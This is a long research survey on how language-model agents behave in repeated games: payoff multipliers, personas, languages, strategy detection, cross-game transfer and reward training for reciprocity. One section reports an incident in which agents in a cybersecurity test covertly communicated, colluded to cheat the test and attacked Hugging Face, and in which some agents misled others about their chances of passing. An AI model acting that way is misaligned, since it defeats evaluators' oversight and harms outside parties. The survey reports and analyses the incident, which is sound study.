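*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests this with ten payoff multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. The game is a criminal interrogation with penalties instead of points. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. The moves are called Option A and Option B. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games.

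| Model | Lowest cooperation rate (multiplier) | Highest cooperation rate (multiplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) |

Even a model unaffected by the multiplier would show some gap between its highest and lowest rates by chance. To estimate the size of that gap, the team reshuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times. All five models' actual gaps were clearly larger, although the effect on Claude and Qwen was small.

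The multiplier also changed how the models ranked, so a ranking based on one set of payoffs may not hold for another. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at a multiplier of 0.01 and the most cooperative at 2.

Most of the large changes happened when the penalties were small fractions. Grok and GPT became less cooperative at these low stakes. A model might reasonably treat a penalty of 0.02 as trivial and give more weight to something else in the story, such as loyalty to a partner, but loyalty should make it more cooperative. Grok's cooperation also fell from 88% at a multiplier of 10 to 65% at 100, then rose to 87% at 1,000, which is hard to explain by a consistent view of the stakes. The researchers suggest that models may process small decimals differently because such numbers are rarer in text, but they didn't test this.

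### When "cooperative" means confessing

Every player in these games also received the sentence "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows how many percentage points higher the models' cooperation rate was with "You are cooperative" than with "You are selfish".

| Model | Multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1 | Larger multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
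| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when the prompt called it cooperative and 80% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers think the story may be ambiguous, because a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation could be one who helps the police, which means betraying the other prisoner. If so, Qwen and Grok followed the instruction sensibly, and the problem was in the prompt.

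This ambiguity doesn't explain Claude's and Gemini's behavior as easily, because the persona's effect reversed when only the size of the penalties changed. To explain the reversal, both models would have had to take "cooperative" to mean helping the police when the penalties were tiny and helping the partner when they were larger.

The personas also make the models' average cooperation rates misleading. Qwen's overall rate of about 44% is the midpoint between 7% with one persona and 80% with the other. Every game used a persona, so we don't know how any of these models would have responded to the multipliers without one.

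### How a program recognises a strategy

The study tests whether the multiplier changes the models' strategies as well as how often they cooperate. It uses FAIRGAME, a software framework that reads the payoffs, number of rounds, model and language from a file, fills in a prompt template, runs the game and records every move. A second program then compares each player's ten moves with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift.

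The comparison rules out strategies that don't fit a player's moves. Suppose Ann cooperates in rounds one and two, Ben first defects in round two, and Ann defects in round three. She can't be playing always cooperate or always defect, but both tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift would make these moves. If Ben cooperated in round three, Ann's next move distinguishes the two, because tit-for-tat would now cooperate, while win-stay, lose-shift would defect again.

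When several strategies fit all ten moves, the program keeps them all as candidates, and a small neural network ranks them. When none fits, the network picks the closest. The researchers trained the network on artificial games played by the four strategies, some with a 5% rate of accidental moves. It identified the right strategy in 98.5% of new games of this kind, but in 81% of games where 20% of moves were accidental.

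That accuracy applies only to players who use one of the four strategies, which don't include Forgiver or grim trigger. In Ann's game, Forgiver would make the same moves as tit-for-tat, and grim trigger the same moves as win-stay, lose-shift, until both players had defected in the same round. A player's moves can therefore match one of the four strategies exactly even when the player is using a different strategy.

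About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay, lose-shift labels went to players whose moves didn't exactly fit any of the four strategies. The labels for constant cooperation and constant defection are more useful. As the multiplier rose from 0.01 to 1,000, the share of Grok players labelled "always defect" fell from 67% to 9%, while the share labelled "always cooperate" rose from 18% to 79%. GPT changed in the same direction but less, and Claude's share of constant defectors hardly changed.

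The team also found that a model's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. This could mean that the models reciprocate weakly. The personas could also explain part of the result, because a player that keeps one persona for ten rounds will tend to repeat its moves whatever its partner does.

### From English to Vietnamese

The prompts in English and Vietnamese describe the same game. The table shows average cooperation in each language over all ten multipliers.

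| Model | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 47% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 84% |

GPT was the most cooperative model in English, but in Vietnamese it cooperated much less than Gemini and Grok. The language also changed how models responded to the size of the payoffs. When the payoff multiplier was 0.1, Grok cooperated 24% of the time in English and 74% in Vietnamese. At 0.01, Grok mostly defected in both languages.

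We can't attribute these differences to culture, because a translation can change the tone of a sentence or the most natural meaning of a word such as "cooperative". The Arabic and Chinese prompts have a more serious fault: they describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. A model that followed this literally might try to collect penalties. The English and Vietnamese prompts don't have this fault, but their wording could still explain differences in play between them.

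### Structure or story?

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing*, tested how much a model's choice depends on the payoffs and how much on the story around them. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 several games in settings such as business and international diplomacy. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting and was poor at telling the games apart. GPT-4 gave more weight to the payoffs but told the games apart only roughly. Llama 2 took both the payoffs and the setting into account.

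Those models are now old, but the distinction is still useful. Newer results show that a model can also be sensitive to parts of the prompt that affect neither the payoffs nor the story, such as bullet points.

It is also risky to sum up a model as one that follows structure or one that follows context. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played a copy of itself in the audit, it barely responded to the moral instructions, but its cooperation collapsed when its persona was rewritten as a list. Whether it looks robust therefore depends on which change is tested.

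### Testing for memorised answers

A model may also respond to a familiar game by repeating what it has read about that game. Researchers can test for this with counterfactual games, which look like a known game but are changed so that the usual answer is wrong.

One way to test this is to swap the names of the two moves, so that players who both choose "defect" get 3 points each instead of 1. A model that goes by the payoffs will play as before under the new names, but one that relies on the words will keep choosing the same word, which now stands for the other move.

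The other method is to change the payoffs and keep the familiar description. For example, the temptation payoff could fall from 5 to 2. A player whose partner cooperates would then earn more by cooperating too, so the textbook argument that defecting is always better would no longer hold. A model that still gives that argument is probably recalling it.

The two methods detect different things, because a model could ignore misleading names and still apply a remembered strategy to payoffs that no longer suit it. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o still cooperated in the first round when Pal and colleagues made mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection. Their prompt didn't call either move "cooperate", so a misleading name can't have caused the cooperation.

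A model that makes a wrong move in a counterfactual game may be repeating a memorised answer, or it may find the unfamiliar game harder and misread a payoff or make an arithmetic mistake. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter should also ask the model what each pair of moves would earn. If it answers correctly and still plays the textbook move, memorisation is a better explanation.

The audit's risk instructions accidentally misdescribe the game. They call cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", but defection is safer within a round because a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get 0. Compared with the standard instructions, the risk instructions changed cooperation between two copies of a model by less than 8 percentage points in every model. Against the four programs, the average size of the change was larger for GPT-5.2 and Claude,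 at about 13 and 9 percentage points. The prompt also gave the correct payoffs, and we can't tell whether the models noticed the contradiction.

### When is sensitivity a fault?

A change in play is reasonable if the new prompt gives the player a reason for it, such as an instruction to be a saint or a statement that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Moral wording is a less clear case. It doesn't change the payoffs, but a player could take the word "exploit" as a sign that the experimenter or the other player disapproves of defection. People's choices can also change when the same problem is worded differently.

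Turning a paragraph into a list or multiplying every payoff by 10 gives the player no reason to play differently. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers sort changes by whether they give such a reason before interpreting the results. If play changes with something that could matter to real players, researchers should limit their claim to the conditions they tested. If it changes with an arbitrary detail, the claim may be about the prompt rather than the model.

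By this standard, the reversal in GPT-5.2's play between the paragraph and the list is a fault, at least for anyone who wants to say how cooperative the model is. The reversal doesn't show that one way of playing was wrong, since either can be defended in the early rounds of a game of known length. But cooperating in the last round can't be defended, because each copy's goal was to maximise its own points. With the paragraph, the two copies cooperated so often overall that at least 49 of their 60 last-round moves must have been cooperative.

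A model that always cooperates will pass any test of rewording, but it will also ignore changes in the payoffs that should affect its play. A sound study should therefore make some changes that shouldn't affect play and others that should, such as raising the chance that the game ends after each round, and check that the model responds only to the second kind.

### What a study should report

A single cooperation rate means little without the full prompt, including the persona, the names of the moves, the payoffs, the language and the way it presents earlier rounds. Researchers should also report how many replies their program couldn't read and how it counted them, since both of these studies counted such replies as defections.

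Researchers should test several wordings, choose them before seeing any results, and report each model separately, because averages can hide large effects. In the payoff study, Grok's cooperation varied by 64 points across the multipliers, but the average for the five models varied by only 15 because the models often moved in opposite directions.

It also helps to state in advance what would count as the same result. A fall in cooperation from 95% to 85% is compatible with the claim that a model usually cooperates, but may not be compatible with the claim that it cooperates more than another model. Testing a claim about forgiveness requires checking how often the model cooperates right after being exploited. The audit reports cooperation and points over whole games, so we can't tell from it whether the labels that Pal and colleagues gave their models, such as Forgiver or grim trigger, would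 still fit if the game were described in a list instead of a paragraph.

Games this short are cheap to run. The payoff study recorded 240,000 moves, including those of a sixth model left out of its main results, and the whole project cost less than $160.

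## Does behaviour in one game predict behaviour in another?

A model's play in one game only weakly predicts its play in another. GPT-4's stubbornness raised its score in the prisoner's dilemma but lowered it in a game where players need to coordinate. Some later models open by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma but often open by defecting in other dilemmas. Few researchers have compared how models play games with how they behave in realistic work, and the largest comparison had mixed results.

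### The Battle of the Sexes

Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet, and they must choose without talking. Game theorists call this game the Battle of the Sexes or, more recently, Bach or Stravinsky. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's points first:

| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
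| **Player 1 chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both ways of meeting are Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking its own favourite with a probability of 10/17. The players then meet in fewer than half the rounds and average only 4.1 points each.

If the game repeats, people often end up taking turns, going to football in one round and ballet in the next. Each player then averages 8.5 points. Going to football every time would give the same total, but one player would always get 10 and the other 7, so taking turns is fairer. It is also stable, because a player who breaks the pattern gets 0 in that round instead of 7 or 10.

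GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite, and GPT-4 chose its favourite every time. They chose the same option in only five rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points when it could have earned 85 by taking turns. GPT-4 did the same when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, or presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. When they changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 had a different favourite, it stuck to that one.

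GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection raised its score because the opponent never retaliated. Stubbornness can also work in the Battle of the Sexes, where a player earns 10 points every round if the partner keeps giving way. GPT-4 scored better than the other players overall, but it did poorly with partners that often chose the option worth fewer points to it. These included the alternating program and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that often chose the option worth more to itself.

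### Predicting the partner first

GPT-4 could predict the program's alternating moves, even though it failed to follow the pattern in its own play. When the researchers asked it during the game to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards. It was correct from round three when it predicted the same moves in the role of an outside observer.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move and think through the outcomes before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 began taking turns in round five. If it chose its favourite in the first four rounds, it would have earned 71 points instead of 50.

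The method also helped people who played against GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 195 participants played ten rounds of each game with either the ordinary version or the one that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played with the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often and scored more points. People were also more likely to think this version was human, though the size of this effect is unclear because the published estimate (0.54) lies outside its own confidence interval (0.05 to 0.42).

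In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who knows the partner's next move should match it. But in a round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a prediction is useful only to a player who also considers later rounds.

### Do newer models take turns?

Little evidence exists on whether newer models take turns. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still uses GPT-4 as its example of a model that fails to do so.

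*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly in several languages. Results varied much more between models and languages in the Battle of the Sexes. Exchanging messages helped players coordinate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Battle of the Sexes they coordinated less with messages than without. The study ran fewer Battle of the Sexes games, so that result is less certain.

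*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models and found that prompting them to reason before answering disrupted play in both coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma. In coordination games, the models nearly always coordinated well when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the second player began to insist on its preferred option and coordination got worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models cooperated steadily when they answered directly, but became less cooperative or more erratic when they reasoned first.

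Players can meet often without taking turns. In some of the study's games, one player got its favourite in every round and the other never adapted. To measure turn-taking, researchers need to report how often each player gets its favourite as well as how often the two meet.

Larger models may be better at coordinating without communication. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players divide items without talking and can lose points if both claim the same one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did better than the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but more reasoning didn't improve the results. The game has only one round, so it can't show whether either model would take turns.

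### The same models in different dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four dilemmas to compare six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model played with every other and was prompted to maximise its own points.

| Game | What a player decides | Why defecting is tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate | A defector gains 1 point whatever the other does |
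| Traveler's dilemma | Which price to name, from $2 to $5 | Both get the lower price, but whoever named it takes $2 from the other |
| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest, the other whether to share the returns | The second player earns more by keeping the returns |
| Public goods, three players | Whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and is split equally | A player gets back only half of each point it puts in |

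In single-round versions, behaviour carried over well. All the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected in every game.

The models' play varied more when the games were repeated, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They did best in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Yet when Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in the first round in all 50 attempts. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do better in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it appears often in their training text.

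GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o also had trouble with the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating and neither gains by defecting alone. So playing well in the prisoner's dilemma does not guarantee playing well in a game with less conflict.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found even larger differences between games in smaller models. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, they tested 41 openly available models in six games, each with two groups of five players. In weakest link, where the reward depends on the lowest effort, 64% of play was close to the best outcome for everyone. The figure was 2.4% in a public goods game and 0.5% in a game about sharing a limited resource.

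The payoffs explain much of this gap. Players in weakest link lose by doing less than everyone else, but in the shared-resource game, a player who takes one more token gains 0.7 points while each of the nine others loses 0.3. A model can therefore look cooperative in one game and selfish in the other even if it gives the group's payoffs the same weight in both.

Lying also depends on the game, as GPT-5.2's broken announcements showed.

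Some models don't adjust their play even between two closely related games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept. In the ultimatum game, the other can refuse, and then both get nothing. The risk of refusal is a reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, but *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten models did. However, a model that already offers half in the dictator game has little reason to offer more.

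### When partners change

Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether models cooperate when they meet a new partner each round. Defecting can still reduce a player's later payoffs, because future partners can see the player's record and refuse to cooperate. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

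| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with a record of the partner's recent games | 0.32 |
| New partner every round, with records of the partner's earlier partners too | 0.23 |

In theory, records can support full cooperation, but the models used them poorly. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time when the partner had just defected.

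That second response is often unfair, because a player who defects to punish a selfish partner also gets a bad record. A longer record would show whether a past defection was a punishment, but the models did worse when they had this information. They also did better with shorter histories, so part of the problem may be that they struggle to read a complicated record.

The score of 0.59 with a fixed partner depends partly on the mix of models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switched to models that earned more, the score rose to 0.99. They didn't run this simulation for changing partners.

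Older models responded differently to changing partners. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma on a ring. Each player had two, four or six fixed neighbours and made one choice per round that applied to all of them. In a comparison condition, players met at random. The design copied an earlier human experiment, in which people cooperated more with fixed neighbours and kept cooperating if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

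GPT-4 cooperated more when players met at random. It cooperated most when it had two neighbours and the benefit of cooperating was high, and less as the number of neighbours grew. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the number of neighbours or the benefit. Han and colleagues conclude that language models don't adapt to the network, which is too strong a claim for GPT-4.

We can't tell whether the difference between GPT-4 and the newer models comes from the models or the instructions, because Han and colleagues told their models to imitate a human, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise points.

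Retaliation also works differently on a ring, because a player that defects to punish one neighbour must defect against its cooperative neighbours too, whereas in a two-player game it can punish a defector without hurting anyone else. We therefore can't predict how a model would treat several partners from its forgiveness rate with one.

### Trust games

In a trust game, one player sends points to another, who decides how many to return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) gave each player 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the receiver got three times that amount. If the sender sends all 12, the receiver has 48 and can return half, leaving both with 24. But in a single round a selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing, and both finish with 12.

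The study tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so its results describe older models. In the single-round game, the chatbots sent about as much as people did in an earlier experiment with 82 women. They differed more from people in how much they returned and in games of up to six rounds. Their responses to the other player's moves looked mostly random, so the human-like amounts they sent in the single-round game did not predict how they would play a longer one.

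Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed its choices more than switching to another chatbot or version of the game. ChatGPT-4 trusted more and returned more than people did when it had unselfish instructions or none. All three chatbots trusted less and returned less than people did when they had selfish instructions.

The random-looking responses may come partly from the method. In each request, a chatbot had to play 30 single-round games or five longer ones against itself, so it wrote both players' moves and didn't have to respond to an independent partner.

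### Predicting choices from a few scenarios

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses a model's behaviour in five to ten calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in others. The study covered seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. The predictions had an average R² of 0.51 and a highest R² of 0.70.

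R² compares the errors in the predictions with the errors from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average. With an R² of 0.51, the squared errors are 49% as large as they would be with the average, which is different from getting 51% of choices right. The typical error is 70% as large, because the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. If guessing a model's average cooperation rate is typically wrong by 30 percentage points, predictions with an R² of 0.51 are typically wrong by 21 points, and those with an R² of 0.70 by about 16.

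Predictions this accurate could help identify situations where a model is likely to defect, but they leave about half the variation unexplained. Some of that may be randomness in the models' answers, which no method could predict. The rest would come from differences between situations that the method doesn't capture.

The result is stronger evidence of transfer if the new scenarios differ more from the earlier ones. Predicting play in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs is much easier than predicting whether a model will take turns. In some scenarios, such as single-round dilemmas, nearly all models also make the same choice. To show that a model's own earlier choices are useful, the method would have to beat predictions based on how other models behave in the same scenario.

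Cuhel and colleagues also found that models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so an instruction that makes one model more cooperative may make another less cooperative.

The models also cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as they did with a copy of themselves. This finding affects experiments where copies of a model play each other. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones and your partner makes the same choice as you with probability q. You average 3q points if you cooperate and q + 5(1 − q) if you defect, so cooperating has the higher average when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since your choice doesn't cause your partner's. But a model that reasons this way may cooperate with a partner it judges to be a copy and defect against one it judges to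 reason differently.

### Do games predict performance in real tasks?

Researchers can make games more realistic by describing them as real situations. *The multi agent minefield*, a forum post, sorts 2,009 scenarios about risks from AI into six games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. But a model that answers a question about an arms race is still only picking an option, so researchers also need to observe models doing longer tasks.

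Kumar and colleagues also gave a data analysis task to the 41 models they had tested in games. Four teams of two or three agents took turns analysing an artificial dataset, for example on animal populations, and produced a scientific report. The teams shared a budget, so if one team spent heavily, the others had less. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

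The table shows how much higher or lower a score was when a model's average in a game was one standard deviation higher. The analysis controls for the model's size, its results on standard tests and its play in the other games.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contributions to avoid a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
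| Larger withdrawals in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more of a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Larger contributions to the group in public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative play robustly predicts better scientific work, but the table doesn't show a consistent pattern. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality. Models that contributed more in the public goods game did worse on two of the three measures.

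Only withdrawals in the O-Ring game are clearly linked in the same direction to all three scores, and it is uncertain what those withdrawals mean. Players withdraw tokens from a shared pool to improve their own work, and the group gets a reward only if every player's work is good enough. Under the game's payoffs, everyone does best if each player withdraws 6 of a possible 10 tokens. If everyone withdraws 5, the work isn't good enough and nobody gets the reward. A low average could therefore mean that a model is careful with shared resources or that it contributes too little.

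The large, opposite figures for the two shared-resource games should also be read with caution. The games are nearly the same, so a model that takes more in one probably takes more in the other. Their effects are therefore hard to separate, and the analysis can give one a large positive value and the other a large negative one. Added together, the two figures imply that a model that took one standard deviation more in both games would have a quality score 0.13 higher, despite being greedier.

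The results also look more certain than they are. They cover 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions, but only 41 models, each with one set of game scores. The published formula doesn't allow for other lasting differences between models, so it treats repeated results from one model almost as if they came from different models. A better test would be to predict the results of models left out of the analysis, which would also show whether the games are useful for screening. The games are faster to run, with all six taking about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the scientific task.

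A prompt that improves play may not improve teamwork. Asking models to consider what other players were thinking improved the group's outcomes in the games, but in the scientific tasks it raised completeness by only 0.023 and made no clear difference to accuracy or quality.

Poor teamwork can also have causes that a game doesn't reveal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* studied tasks where an agent loses nothing by helping another, and found that models can still fail to cooperate. The study separated failures to cooperate from lack of skill by automating one side of the communication. Explicit procedures doubled the performance of less capable models, while tiny rewards for sharing helped models that cooperated too little.

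### Agents that gave up their own success

Agents have also helped each other when doing so could hurt their own results. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. Many of the agents found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat on the test, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

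This looks like cooperation in a public goods game, where a player gives up points to benefit the whole group, except that some of these agents could help with almost no loss to their own scores. Agents that recruited others for the experiments often looked for those with little of their budget left. The recruiters also told some agents that they had already lost their chance of passing, because they had seen an answer in a way they believed would disqualify them.

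Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for agents' sacrifices in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Models may give in to pressure from other agents because they were trained to be agreeable, they may imitate human stories of self-sacrifice, or their training may have rewarded group success. A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, favours the third explanation. All three are hypotheses, and they make different predictions. If pressure is the cause, agents should make fewer sacrifices when nobody asks them to. Agents that have learned to value the group's success should still make sacrifices unasked, as long as they know the group will benefit.

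Researchers could test this in a game by varying how much a player gives up by helping and whether other players ask for help. METR had no access to the main model involved and couldn't run such tests on it, so we don't know whether that model's play in ordinary games would have given any warning of what it did.

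## Can training teach strategies that carry over to new games and opponents?

Training can teach a model to reciprocate, and in one set of experiments the model kept doing so against opponents it hadn't trained with. There is much less evidence that a strategy learned in one game carries over to another. Models trained by reward in the most common way tend to defect, because they learn only from their own points.

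### Why ordinary training leads to defection

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and a program adjusts it after each batch, making moves more likely if they led to more points than average and less likely if they led to fewer. Researchers call the difference from the average a move's advantage. When two models learn this way at the same time, the method treats each model's opponent as a fixed part of the environment, although the opponent is learning too.

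Suppose your partner cooperates 90% of the time after you cooperate and 60% of the time after you defect. If the partner cooperates with probability x in this round, defecting earns you 1 + x points more than cooperating, so you gain at least 1.6. In the next round, the partner is 30 percentage points less likely to cooperate. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 or 4 points to you, depending on your own move, so you lose at most 1.2. Defecting therefore earns you more overall, and training makes it more likely. Cooperating would earn more if the partner retaliated more reliably, but the partner is learning in the same way and starts to defect even after you cooperate.

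Piche and colleagues (2025) found this drift in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in all three games they tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above what mutual defection earns, then fell to that level. Because the games lasted ten rounds, the models might have learned to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on, but making the length random made no difference. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with a different learning algorithm. Two copies of Google's small Gemma 2 2B, each learning from its own points, ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round.

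### Rewarding reciprocity

A player could do better by considering how its moves affect what the opponent learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 algorithm, does this by calculating the opponent's next learning step, and small networks trained with it learned tit-for-tat. But the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters in the network, and for a language model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a later method, M-FOS, which influences the opponent's learning without an explicit model of the opponent.

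Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces a move's advantage with this credit:

credit for player 1's move in round t = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S₁(t),

where S₁(t) = γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …

A₁(t) is player 1's advantage, or how much better than average its points turned out from round t onwards. A₂(t) is the opponent's advantage over the same rounds. S₁(t) is the sum of player 1's advantages from earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones because γ is slightly below 1. β sets the strength of the added term, and when β is 0 the method is ordinary training.

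The added term changes sign depending on how player 1 has fared so far:

| Player 1's earlier rounds | Moves that help the opponent | Moves that hurt the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than average | Less likely | More likely |

The method assumes that the more an action is worth to the opponent, the more often the opponent chooses it. Player 1 can therefore encourage an action that helped player 1 by making the following rounds go well for the opponent, and discourage a harmful one by making them go badly.

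For example, the team used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann's advantage in round four was +2, ignoring earlier rounds, and that if she cooperates in round five, her advantage is −1 and Ben's is +2. Her credit for cooperating is −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 1.8, or about +0.6, so training makes this move more likely even though it lowers her score. If round four had gone badly for her, with an advantage of −2, her credit would be about −2.6.

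The strength of the added term, β, must be chosen carefully. If β is too small, the models become greedy as before. If it is too large, they can raise their credit by playing badly on purpose, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The team therefore chose a separate value for each game. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, with one such term for each opponent.

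The training program needs both players' points to calculate the credit. After training, the model sees only what an ordinary player would see.

### How the trained models scored

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, eight times on each game. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the division of hats, books and balls described earlier, which they call Split No-Comm, and a game of their own called Trust-and-Split. Each round of Trust-and-Split has four steps:

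1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.
2. Each player sends the other a message.
3. Both propose how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.
4. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round.

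If both players are honest and leave all the coins to the winning hand, they average 50 points each. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. A player with the losing hand who asks for everything gains 5 points and lowers the other player's score by 50.

The table shows average points per round in the two games about dividing items. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors are simple programs. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the team trained models to play these roles, rewarding cooperators for both players' total points and defectors for only their own.

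| First player | Second player | Split No-Comm: first, second | Trust-and-Split: first, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Defector | Defector | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

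The models trained with Advantage Alignment did much better with each other than defectors did. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and with themselves, and lost only the first round against a constant defector. In a comparison that used three training runs, they averaged 2.96 points a round with themselves. Always defecting in the tenth and final round would have limited this average to 2.8, so they must usually have cooperated to the end.

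These averages combine successful and failed runs. In each game in the table, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The six successful Trust-and-Split runs must have averaged about 46 points when playing themselves, close to the maximum of 50.

The failed runs may also explain why the models seem to exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the two failed runs treated cooperators the way the trained defectors did, the other six averaged about 43 points and the cooperators about 44, so those six didn't exploit them. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 points for the successful runs and 114 for the cooperators, so even the successful runs probably exploited cooperators.

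Without the added term, the models became greedy in all three runs of each game. In Split No-Comm, they also became greedy unless they trained partly against older versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, the models hardly improved unless the program compared games with the same hands, so that luck didn't affect the comparison.

### A model that learned to misstate the rules

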